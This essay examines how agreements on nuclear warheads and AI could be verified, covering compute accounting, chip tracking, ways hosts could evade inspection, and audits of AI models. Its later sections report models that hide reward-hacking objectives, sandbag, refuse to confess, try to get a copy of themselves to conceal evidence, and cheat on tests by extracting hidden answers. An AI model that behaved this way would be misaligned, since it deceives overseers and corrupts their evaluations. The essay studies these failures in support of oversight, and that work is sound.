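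If the inspector supplies the device, the host has to worry that it records secrets, so each side wants to examine it. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls the host's examination certification and the inspector's authentication. Certification, however, gives the host an opportunity to tamper. Under New START, the American-Russian arms treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could partly take it apart, with an inspector present, and kept it in its own storage between uses. The risk was limited because the treaty allowed only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. A device that has to recognise a real warhead would be more complicated and easier to rig.

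Some designers have responded by making the device simple enough for both sides to check every part. Kütt and Glaser built theirs around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers. It has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor, and outsiders have mapped its entire circuit. It also seems implausible that anyone hid a weakness in the chip to defeat this kind of warhead inspection, because the chip was designed first. In two or three minutes, the prototype sorts gamma rays into twelve energy ranges and compares the counts with a template.

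In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) built a device with no digital electronics. It sends a neutron beam through the object and counts the neutrons that arrive in agreed time windows, which shows whether particular isotopes have absorbed some of them. The device has about 500 ordinary parts that technicians can X-ray or test one by one, and only 15 of them handle the sensitive raw signal. In a trial, it distinguished highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a real warhead component, from depleted uranium, the stand-in for a fake. But somebody could still substitute a doctored part in the factory or in transit, and Kowitt and colleagues leave authenticating the detector, power supply and cables to future work.

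Vavrek and colleagues propose testing the whole instrument instead. Before handing it over, the inspector runs it through a secret random series of settings and records the output. When she gets it back, she repeats the series, and a clear difference suggests tampering. One attack they considered was a program that counts a tenth of the gamma rays twice during the expected inspection. A host could use it to keep a tenth of the nuclear material from every weapon and still pass. The method detected the two kinds of tampering they tried, but a state could try many others. Vavrek and colleagues describe authentication as an unsolved problem in arms control.

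With an information barrier, then, the inspector's side needs experts in circuits rather than warheads. This helps because states can discuss circuits openly. According to the UK Government, engineers in a joint British and Norwegian project built a device to detect cobalt-60 instead of weapons material so that both teams could talk freely about the technical problems. But the inspector still learns nothing about a warhead that the host never submits. And when the light turns red, she can't tell from the device whether the cause is a fake warhead or a fault. Plans for monitoring AI chips, which also hold their owners' secrets, face the same problem of trust.

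### Checking a proof with a coin

*Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) judges such schemes by whether they accept real warheads, reject fakes and keep secrets. Computer scientists apply the first two tests, called completeness and soundness, to interactive proofs. In these proofs, a checker with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover and gains good reason to believe a claim that the checker could not have worked out alone.

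A colour-blind inspector can test a host's claim that two balls, which look identical to her, have different colours. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the host whether she did. If the colours differ, he can always answer correctly. If he can't tell the balls apart, he has to guess, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, she can be almost certain that he can tell them apart, without seeing the colours herself. This doesn't prove that the colours differ, because he might be relying on a scratch.

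Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, devised a similar check in the 1970s for the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Suppose a host multiplies two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and claims that the answer is C. The inspector could repeat the multiplication, but with the schoolbook method she would need n³ multiplications of single numbers. Instead she tosses a coin n times to make a column r of zeros and ones, multiplies both sides by it, and checks whether

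A(Br) = Cr

She calculates Br first and then multiplies the result by A, so she never has to calculate AB. If C is correct, the two sides are always equal.

If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. The ith entry of Dr is d times the jth entry of r, plus a sum that depends only on r's other entries. That sum can cancel the first term for at most one of the jth entry's two possible values, 0 and 1. Since a fair coin flip determines that entry, a wrong answer passes the check with probability at most one half.

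For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the host writes 51 instead of 50. If r is (1, 0), both sides come to (19, 43) and the inspector misses the error. If r is (0, 1), the left side is (22, 50) and the right side is (22, 51), so she catches it. She also catches it with (1, 1) but misses it with (0, 0), so two of the four possible columns expose the error.

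If she repeats the check 20 times with fresh coin tosses, the chance that a wrong answer goes undetected is at most 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. For matrices of 1,000 by 1,000, each round multiplies a matrix by a column three times, and each of those steps takes a million single multiplications. Twenty rounds therefore take about 60 million, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method. The difference grows with the size of the matrices. At 10,000 by 10,000, she needs 6 billion multiplications instead of a trillion.

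The coin tosses work equally well against every trick, so the inspector's misses are independent and repetition helps here. The tosses must stay secret until the host has committed to an answer. If he knew that two entries of r were both 1, he could add an amount to one of the two corresponding numbers in a row of C and subtract it from the other, and the errors would cancel.

To check a matrix multiplication, the inspector doesn't have to know what the matrices are for or how the host multiplied them. She only needs to do arithmetic and trust a proof that a mathematician can check in a few minutes. Since training an AI model consists largely of multiplying matrices, this check looks promising for AI inspection. But the developer would have to let her use matrices that contain its secrets, or find a way to prove the result without showing them. Chips also round their results, so she would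 have to tolerate small differences, which might hide cheating. Even if she verified every multiplication, she would know only that the host had done the arithmetic correctly, not whether the model was permitted.

Interactive proofs can cover far more than multiplication. In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed that they exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But the claim being proved must be exact. "This training run used fewer than 10^25 operations" could qualify, once the parties agree on what counts as an operation and where a run begins and ends. Rules that forbid the operation rather than the motive, as the consultants of 1946 proposed, are easier to make exact. "No one has misused this model" can't be made exact, because it covers people's intentions, uses no one has thought of yet, and copies of the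 weights the inspector has never heard of.

A host can also meet the exact terms of a claim while defeating its purpose. Volkswagen's cars did meet the nitrogen oxide limit on the official laboratory test, so the company could have honestly proved that claim.

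## Inspecting data centres and limiting computing power

A limit on training compute is one of the few AI rules that governments could define precisely enough to check. Inspectors could check it partly by counting machines and reading meters, which is why many proposals for verifying AI agreements begin with the chips.

### Why compute is like uranium

To build a model, a developer needs compute, data and algorithms, the methods by which a program learns. Data and algorithms are information, much of which an engineer can carry out of a building on a small drive. Compute requires expensive machines that fill halls, use a lot of electricity and give off heat. Like uranium in 1946, it is essential and hard to hide in large quantities.

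Few firms supply the equipment and parts needed to make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of eight proposals for AI agreements, report that ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and three firms supply the high-speed memory. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that each item on the nuclear exporters' dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. By this measure, overseers could monitor the supply of chips more easily than the supply of nuclear equipment. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could use a plant's floor area or its number of printing machines to estimate the most chips it can produce.

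The comparison with nuclear material fails because training a model doesn't use up the chips. A bomb contains the uranium or plutonium that went into it, so material missing from the accounts is evidence of a violation. After a forbidden training run, every chip is still in its rack, and an inspector who counts them finds nothing wrong. She has to account for how the chips' computing time was used, which she can't count afterwards.

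The other difference is that a bomb needs a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium, fixed by physics, while developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. A quantity of chips that is harmless this year may therefore be dangerous in three years.

### What an inspector can see without understanding the work

The simplest inspection is counting the chips. Wasil and colleagues would also have inspectors confirm that a data centre uses only approved types of chip, that nobody has tampered with them, and that the site's total computing power is below any agreed cap. An inspector could learn most of this from a manual, except how to check for tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Cameras could cover the time between visits, since they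 mainly have to show that nobody has moved or altered the chips.

Inspectors could also check some chips from a distance. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes three ways to confirm that exported chips are where they should be: inspecting the data centre by video, asking the buyer to send back chips at short notice, and timing how long a chip takes to answer servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within five thousandths of a second can't be more than 750 kilometres from the server. The inspector needs no knowledge of chips to use this result, but somebody has to make sure that the right chip sent the answer. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key to prove this, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a determined state.

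Buildings and electricity use also provide clues to where data centres are. Researchers often measure compute in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and 10,000 of these draw about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that they would fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. An analyst can therefore identify a likely data centre from a satellite photograph, but cannot tell what its owner does there.

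Electricity records are harder to interpret from outside. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A power meter is more useful inside a declared site. If a host declares 1,000 H100s and the site draws 10 megawatts, far more than those chips need, the host has to explain the difference. Inspectors at Tarmiya also became suspicious because the electrical load didn't fit the declared use.

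### Telling training from ordinary use

Chips do the same basic arithmetic whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions, so an inspector has to look for indirect differences, such as how much data crosses the network. In a large training run, thousands of chips each process part of the text and then pool the corrections they have calculated for the weights. For a model with a trillion weights, a single exchange could amount to terabytes, whereas the answer to a customer's question is a few kilobytes of text.

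Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to restrict what chips can do. The host would divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything outside. The slow connections could carry answers to customers but not the corrections that a large training run needs. The inspector would check the cabling, and cameras would show whether anyone changed it. Like the 1946 ban on private uranium mines, this rule would forbid a physical thing, here fast connections between groups, instead of a use.

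The inspector then needs to know only what the permitted network looks like. Whoever sets the limit must know how developers train models and how their methods might change, because a training technique that worked over slow connections would make the limit useless. The limit also has a drawback for the host, since the connections might be too slow for permitted services that handle images or video.

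Another option is to have an expert inspect the code once and then rely on sensors. The host runs its usual permitted work while the inspector reads the code and records the chips' power use and network activity. After that, she watches only the sensors and asks to see the code again if the readings change. Scher and Thiergart think this is much more reliable than classifying readings without a baseline. But nobody knows how stable the readings would be over time, and the inspector may struggle to confirm that the code she is shown is what the chips are running.

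An inspector can also test the host's records by repeating some of the work. During training, developers save snapshots of the model's weights. If the inspector starts from one snapshot and runs the declared program on the declared data, she should get weights very close to the next snapshot. She only has to repeat a random sample of these steps, on a computer that both sides trust, and the computer can report whether the results match without revealing the model. She doesn't need to know what the model is for. A clever host might still produce convincing records of work it never did, so researchers are developing further tests of the code and data.

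*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre instead of monitoring each chip. The overseer stores only a short code calculated from each piece of traffic, and the code would change if anyone altered that traffic. The host must later show that its declared work matches the stored codes. Presumably the overseer would also have to check that the declared work was enough to keep the chips busy, because a training run can continue for weeks without sending much data outside.

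### Accounting for chip time

These methods are used in what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The host shows what its chips did for most of the year, and the inspector checks whether the unexplained computing time is enough for a violation.

A site with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, can perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If the rule forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP, even the smallest forbidden run would use about 8 per cent of that capacity. To rule one out, the inspector has to account for at least 92 per cent of the site's capacity. At a site with 100,000 of the same chips, she has to account for more than 99 per cent.

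The inspector's errors have to be smaller than the remainder, which is difficult. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that the host honestly describes as 10^25 FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10^25 on the chips. A host could overstate the repetition and use the difference for something else. To judge such a claim, the inspector needs to know how efficiently a competent developer would have done the same work, which requires much more knowledge than counting chips.

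### What Scher and Thiergart thought feasible

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how soon each method could be ready. The table gives their estimates and what the host would have to allow for each method.

| Check | Feasibility | Time needed | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and keeping a registry | High | Under 1 year | Entry to data centres |
| Limiting connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year | Entry, cameras and control of cabling |
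| Comparing sensor readings with a baseline | High | Under 2 years | Sensors and temporary access to code |
| Locating chips by response time | High | 2–4 years | Chips with well-protected keys |
| Repeating parts of declared training | Medium | 1–5 years | A data centre that both sides trust |
| Secure devices that monitor or restrict chips | Medium | 2–5 years | New hardware |

Some of these periods have now passed, but the tools are still not ready. Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that checks on how chips are used still need significant research and development. The estimates probably assumed prompt funding.

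Scher and Thiergart also argue that states can make up for missing technology by granting inspectors more access. If inspectors may read all the code on a host's chips, they don't need a secure device to classify it. But they then have to be good programmers who know how developers train models, and reading the code exposes secrets that the device was supposed to protect.

Wasil and colleagues reached a similar view earlier in 2024. They sorted ten methods by the cooperation each requires. A state can use some of them alone, such as satellites and customs records. Others need the host to admit inspectors, and the rest need agreement on the design of chips. They thought states could build on long experience with the first group, but that these methods would miss violations in software. They expected inspectors at AI developers to need specialised expertise, because they would examine code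 and computing resources rather than physical materials.

### Six layers of verification

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) break the inspector's problem into four questions. Did the host do the work it declared? Did that work follow the rules? Did the declared chips do anything else? Does the host have other chips? A verification regime is about as good as its weakest check, because a host that wants to cheat will exploit that one.

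Baker and colleagues describe six sets of methods, which they call layers. They think any one layer could be enough to answer all four questions if states implemented it fully. The layers are largely independent, so a weakness in one need not affect the others.

One layer relies on security features inside AI chips. A chip would start only with approved system software, which would record and sign what the chip ran. This could give the overseer the clearest view of the host's work, but she would have to trust the chip. Such features have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues mention a highly certified Intel security component that a graduate student broke with a laptop in 2020. Manufacturers often can't fix a hardware flaw after they have made the chip, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

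Two layers use devices separate from the chips. Taps on the cables would sample the data that chips exchange, sensors would record physical signs such as power use, and trusted computers would rerun samples of the declared work. Engineers could design these devices for security rather than speed and add them to existing chips. But each side would worry that the other had rigged the devices, as with the sealed instruments for warheads. Baker and colleagues expect that hosts could get around both the chips' own features and the separate devices until research makes substantial progress.

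The remaining layers, which rely on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. States have experience with all of these and could start using them soon. How well these layers work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

An interviewer doesn't have to understand everything an engineer tells her. She could ask two engineers separately which project had used most of the chips in March, and notice if their answers differed. If they then gave a technical reason for the difference, she or a colleague would need enough interactional expertise to judge it. Inspectors can also learn from interviews why the host did something, which they can't learn from any sensor.

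Because people are ready to carry out checks before the devices are, verification under an agreement signed soon would resemble nuclear inspection in the 1990s more than the automated systems described in many of the proposals.

### Evasion and undeclared data centres

Wasil and colleagues list ways to evade each of their methods, and Scher and Thiergart discuss similar ones. A host might conceal a data centre, falsify logs, disguise training as permitted work, split a run across several sites, use older or domestically made chips, tamper with monitoring hardware, or let only a few people know about the project. Scher and Thiergart estimate that some disguises would add only about 20 per cent to the cost, which a state could easily afford.

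Technical understanding helps inspectors most in detecting disguised work and false logs, because they have the evidence in front of them and must recognise what is wrong with it. It helps much less in finding a hidden data centre, and even expert analysts may miss a small one.

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how data centres become harder to detect as they get smaller. In a test they cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Their 10-megawatt figure comes from this test alone. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a host could also try to hide larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out deliberately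 hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Records of chip sales help limit what a host can hide. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the data centres of only 15 per cent. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for several very large secret sites. Better tracking of new chips would stop that number from growing but would not find the chips already missing.

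For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings. Tracking also requires less from the inspectors, who would follow each numbered chip from one owner to the next, much as customs officers do with goods.

### A limit that is easy to state and hard to set

Governments have begun to use compute thresholds in AI rules, including the European Union's AI Act. Belfield wrote in 2024 that 10^26 FLOP had emerged as a standard threshold for additional scrutiny. He explains that governments would prefer to regulate dangerous abilities directly, but they can know the amount of compute in advance, while they often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained it.

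An inspector who enforces a computing-power threshold can ignore what the model is for. Such a threshold also does not affect most developers, because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs.

Experts disagree widely about where to limit training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that would forbid training above a fixed amount. One sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, another at 10^25, and two at 10^27, a thousand times the lowest. The 10^24 proposal, which Scher helped to write, would also require monitoring of training from 10^22 FLOP upwards and set a separate limit of 10^23 for further training of existing models.

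The number also becomes outdated. Suppose a group of experts decides that models trained with 10^25 FLOP are dangerous, and developers then improve their methods so that the same result takes a third of the compute each year. After t years, the dangerous model takes

10^25 / 3^t

After two years, a host could build what the experts wanted to prevent with about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a ninth of the limit.

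The rate of improvement makes a large difference. If the compute needed halves each year, the figure after two years is 2.5 × 10^24, but if it falls tenfold each year, the figure is 10^23. Rule-makers can't just look up the right rate, because a rate measured in small training runs may be wrong for large ones, and the reverse. Scher cites research showing that several of the most important improvements have different effects at the two scales.

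Lowering the limit to keep up makes the inspector's job harder. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example need about a month to reach 10^25 FLOP. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, 1,000 chips could train an equivalent model in about a month two years later, and 100 chips could do it in about five weeks after four years. The inspector would then have to find a site the size of a shipping container instead of one that satellites can usually detect.

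Declared sites also become harder to check as the limit falls if the overseer relies on compute accounting, because she has to explain more of each site's capacity. At the site with 10,000 chips, a limit of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP is less than 1 per cent of a year's capacity, so an error she could once tolerate might now hide a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a lower limit doesn't by itself weaken the monitoring of known chips, because the overseer watches each chip individually. This is true if she can identify every chip's work exactly.

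Baker and colleagues think that overseers probably can't permanently prevent people from reaching a particular ability. They propose using verification to watch the most advanced development, so that governments can prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. This seems more realistic than a permanent limit, but the people who revise the line would have even more to understand. They would have to know what the newest models can do, how quickly others could copy them and whether the defences are ready.

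### Judging what a training run is for

Suppose an inspector has confirmed that a host trained a model of permitted size on computer code and reports of security flaws. The host might want to repair its own software or break into someone else's. The chips, power readings and compute total would be the same either way, and the code and data might look similar too. To judge which purpose was more likely, the inspector would need to understand computer security, know what else the host was working on, and probably talk to its staff.

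Some rules about purpose can be turned into rules about data. If an agreement banned certain biological sequences from training data, a program could search for them. Biologists would have to list the banned sequences, but the inspector could work from that list. Baker and colleagues treat writing such rules as a separate, unsolved problem and warn that a technical rule may not fully capture the policy behind it.

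### What leaves little physical trace

Scher asks how states could verify a ban on research that would make AI more capable. He cites a study of the algorithmic ideas behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of the ideas using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Eight H100s draw roughly as much power as an electric shower. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small, and an idea that a researcher works out on paper needs no chips.

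An idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large one, so researchers eventually need more compute. Scher therefore suggests checking the code for training runs on monitored chips for new methods. This would make it hard for a group with a small secret laboratory to exploit its discoveries in large declared data centres.

This review would demand more of an inspector than any other task in a data centre. To recognise a new method, she has to know the existing ones, including those that companies keep secret from each other. Scher would give much of the work to an AI system that reports only possible violations. The overseer would have to ensure that the system always examined the right code and that nobody could fool it, so she would still need experts who understood both the research and the AI system.

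Changes to an existing model are also hard to detect, because giving a capable model new skills or removing its refusals takes far less compute than the original training did. Scher and Thiergart expect much of the future danger to come from such changes and from how people use finished models. A limit on large training runs covers neither, and Baker and colleagues deliberately confine their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for months. An overseer usually has to test the model itself to find out what a small change has done.

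People may be the best source of evidence for work that needs few chips. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance the leading models, so inspectors could interview many of them and offer protection to those who report violations. He also suggests placing full-time auditors in the organisations most likely to break the rules. But he expects AI systems to take over much, perhaps all, of this research, which would leave fewer people who know enough to report a violation.

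## Judging an AI model by testing it from outside

In an early test of hacking ability, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo attacked programs with a common kind of security flaw and succeeded in 5 per cent of cases. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it succeeded in 71 per cent of cases at the first attempt, and in all of them when it could try several times. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) uses this case to argue that testers can put a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one.

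### What a failed test shows

A model that completes a task can do it, but one that fails may still be able to. The tester may have phrased the task badly, left out a tool or stopped too soon, or the model may have refused or deliberately performed below its ability.

Bad luck is the easiest of these to deal with. Suppose a model would succeed at a dangerous task in a share p of its attempts. The chance that a tester sees no success in n attempts is

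(1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, a tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 37 per cent chance of seeing no successes. A criminal who makes 500 attempts has a better than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the tester instead makes 300 attempts and they all fail, she can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below 1 per cent.

But her confidence applies only to the tasks, instructions and tools she used. If GPT-4 Turbo's first testers had run their test another thousand times, their estimate would have been more precise but still wrong. Evaluators now widely accept this limit, which *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls a commonplace. Tests of behaviour have the same weakness. A tester who tempts a model to misbehave may catch it doing so, but she can't show that it never would.

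Barnett and Thiergart think testers could in principle rule out misuse of a current model if they were better than any attacker at drawing out its dangerous abilities. The developer can give testers an advantage by supplying a version without safety training or by letting them train the model further. If they still can't draw out a dangerous ability, people with less skill and access probably can't either. Testers lose this advantage if the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them. Barnett and Thiergart expect testers to outperform amateurs but perhaps not hostile states. Even the best testers can miss a danger that nobody has thought of.

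Technical understanding matters much more when testers find nothing. A layperson can accept that a model wrote a working attack if an expert confirms that the attack works. But to judge a report that the model could not write one, they have to know how hard the testers tried and whether anyone else could have done better.

### What outsiders can learn from queries

An outsider who can only send a model questions and read its answers has black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least this much, because it lets them observe the system's behavior directly instead of relying on its maker's description. They can also give the same test to models with completely different designs. A biologist can therefore judge whether a model's answers about viruses are dangerous without knowing how anyone built the model.

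Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible questions. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers have to guess which questions matter and may miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers. They found that outside audits of leading models had mostly relied on black-box access.

Companies have reasons to limit inspectors to testing from outside. When Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. Google had a point about code, because a modern model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, but that doesn't justify withholding the weights.

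### Weights, documents and staff

Some developers let outsiders see part of a model's workings, which Casper and colleagues call grey-box access. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. A tester who can read these probabilities can work out how likely a particular answer is, even if the model would give it only once in a million tries. With queries alone, she might have to ask a million times to see that answer once.

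White-box access covers the weights and everything the model calculates while producing an answer. An auditor with this access can use a program to search for inputs that make the model fail, which is usually much faster than guessing. She can also train the model a little further, which may reveal dangerous knowledge that its refusals had hidden.

Access to a model's internals may also provide some evidence that the model lacks a fault. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. With queries alone, an auditor can only collect answers and look for flattery. With white-box access, she can train a simple program to predict a user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program can't distinguish conservatives from liberals, the model is less likely to be treating them differently. But the program may fail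 because it is a poor one, so the auditor needs to know enough to rule that out. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to do such analysis thoroughly on large models.

Documents can reveal problems that are hard to find in the model itself. Casper and colleagues call access to training data, code, records of how the developer worked, and the results of its own tests "outside-the-box access". An auditor might learn that the people who rated a model's answers during training all came from one country, and then check for the biases this could cause. She can also see what the company has already tested and focus on what it hasn't. But she has to trust that the documents are accurate, because she often can't verify them.

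A developer's staff can tell an outsider about events that a short test would probably miss. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI had answered METR's written questions and told it about incidents during the company's own use of the model. In some of these, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR could consider only incidents that OpenAI had noticed and was willing to share.

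*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators still often get only black-box access, and for days rather than weeks. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Two organisations that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, had less than a week. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually don't have time to design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. Even a good team may therefore get the 5 per cent result rather than the 71 per cent one if it has to hurry.

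Charnock and colleagues would match evaluators' access to the risk a model poses. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a model with a sudden jump in abilities might call for full access to its internals and comprehensive information about its training and safeguards. Developers worry that outsiders will leak trade secrets or the model's weights. They can reduce this risk by letting evaluators run their tools on the developer's servers, so the weights never leave.

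### Hiding something in a model for auditors to find

Researchers can measure how good auditors are by planting a secret in a model and checking whether the auditors find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking and to conceal this objective. Reward hacking means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing what the developer wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

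Three successes in four attempts prove that auditors can sometimes uncover a hidden objective, but they provide very little information about how often auditors would. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 19 and 99 per cent.

Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill. If only one team fails, and it is the one with less access than the others, the result could still be chance. Even if access made no difference, a single failure would fall on that team one time in four. The team might also have had weaker auditors. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need many teams, with access assigned at random.

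*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment, in which the same people tried again with more access. A group led by the UK's AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which concealed some of their abilities. A team of three or four auditors spent up to 160 working hours on the models and could examine their internal activity. The auditors judged only one of the five correctly. They missed one of the two deceptive models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

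The auditors were then allowed to train the models and given up to 80 more hours. They found the deceptive model they had missed, but still judged only two of the five correctly, slightly worse than chance. Their skill was roughly constant, but they also had more time and had already studied the models, so the extra access may not be the only reason their results changed. Taylor and colleagues note that one team can't provide statistical guarantees. The false accusations are still worrying, because developers would soon stop taking an inspectorate seriously if it accused every harmless model.

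### The same access in better hands

Sheshadri and colleagues avoided the shortage of human auditors by using an AI system instead. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or giving Anthropic's researchers only praise. They also trained the models not to confess. The automated auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Because the auditor was the same throughout, the comparison shows the effect of the tools much more clearly than a contest between human teams.

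Using conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. Adding a tool that let it give the model raw text to continue, outside the usual question-and-answer format, made almost no difference. When a second AI system wrote many varied texts for the auditor to use with the same tool, the success rate rose to 58 per cent. The auditor had the same access to the model in both cases, so the improvement came from using that access better.

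Tools that read or altered the models' internals did worse than the best black-box tools. On the models trained more effectively not to confess, the auditor did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone. This is evidence that deeper access doesn't automatically make an audit better.

The internals still matter, however, because the auditor sometimes had the evidence and failed to understand it. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems. A tool that examined its internals found a strong clue, signs of the input and output formats used in programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. An experienced programmer might have seen the connection.

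Human experts might do better than the auditor, which was a small AI model. Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviours by narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than faults that develop by accident, so real faults might be harder to find. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on conversation by more than about two percentage points, so for some secrets neither more access nor better tools helped much.

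### Three scores for the same model

An overseer can misread a result even when the developer and the tester are both honest. METR tests models on software tasks to estimate their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. During the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

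When METR counted each attempt to cheat as a failure, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving those attempts out raised the estimate to 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust.

A customer who wants to know how much work the model can do without cheating should probably look at the lowest figure. An overseer worried that a model will ignore rules can't dismiss the cheating, because breaking into a test also takes skill. But a model that steals the answer to a long task hasn't shown it can do the task, so the highest figure isn't simply the more cautious choice.

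METR used other evidence, including test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of its rivals. It concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible. Readers could not have reached this conclusion from the three time horizons alone. They also had to take some of the evidence on trust, because METR had signed a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve the report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but also says the public should not treat such an evaluation as robust formal oversight.

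Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's score as 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that uses OpenAI's own features. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets the model choose which notes to keep. OpenAI's features preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise long histories.

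OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when OpenAI staff switched on similar features. The company benefits from high scores, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, also found a large effect.

The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models. The higher score is more useful to an overseer who wants to know what a determined user might do with a model, since that user will choose the best software available. Comparing scores from different harnesses leads to mistakes. TNW, a technology news site, admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. On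 the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

### When the test itself is wrong

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI put together in 2024, is a set of 500 programming problems in which a model has to change real software and automatic checks decide whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 of the problems and found serious flaws in at least 59.4 per cent of them. The checks for one problem required a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned, so a model could write good code and still fail.

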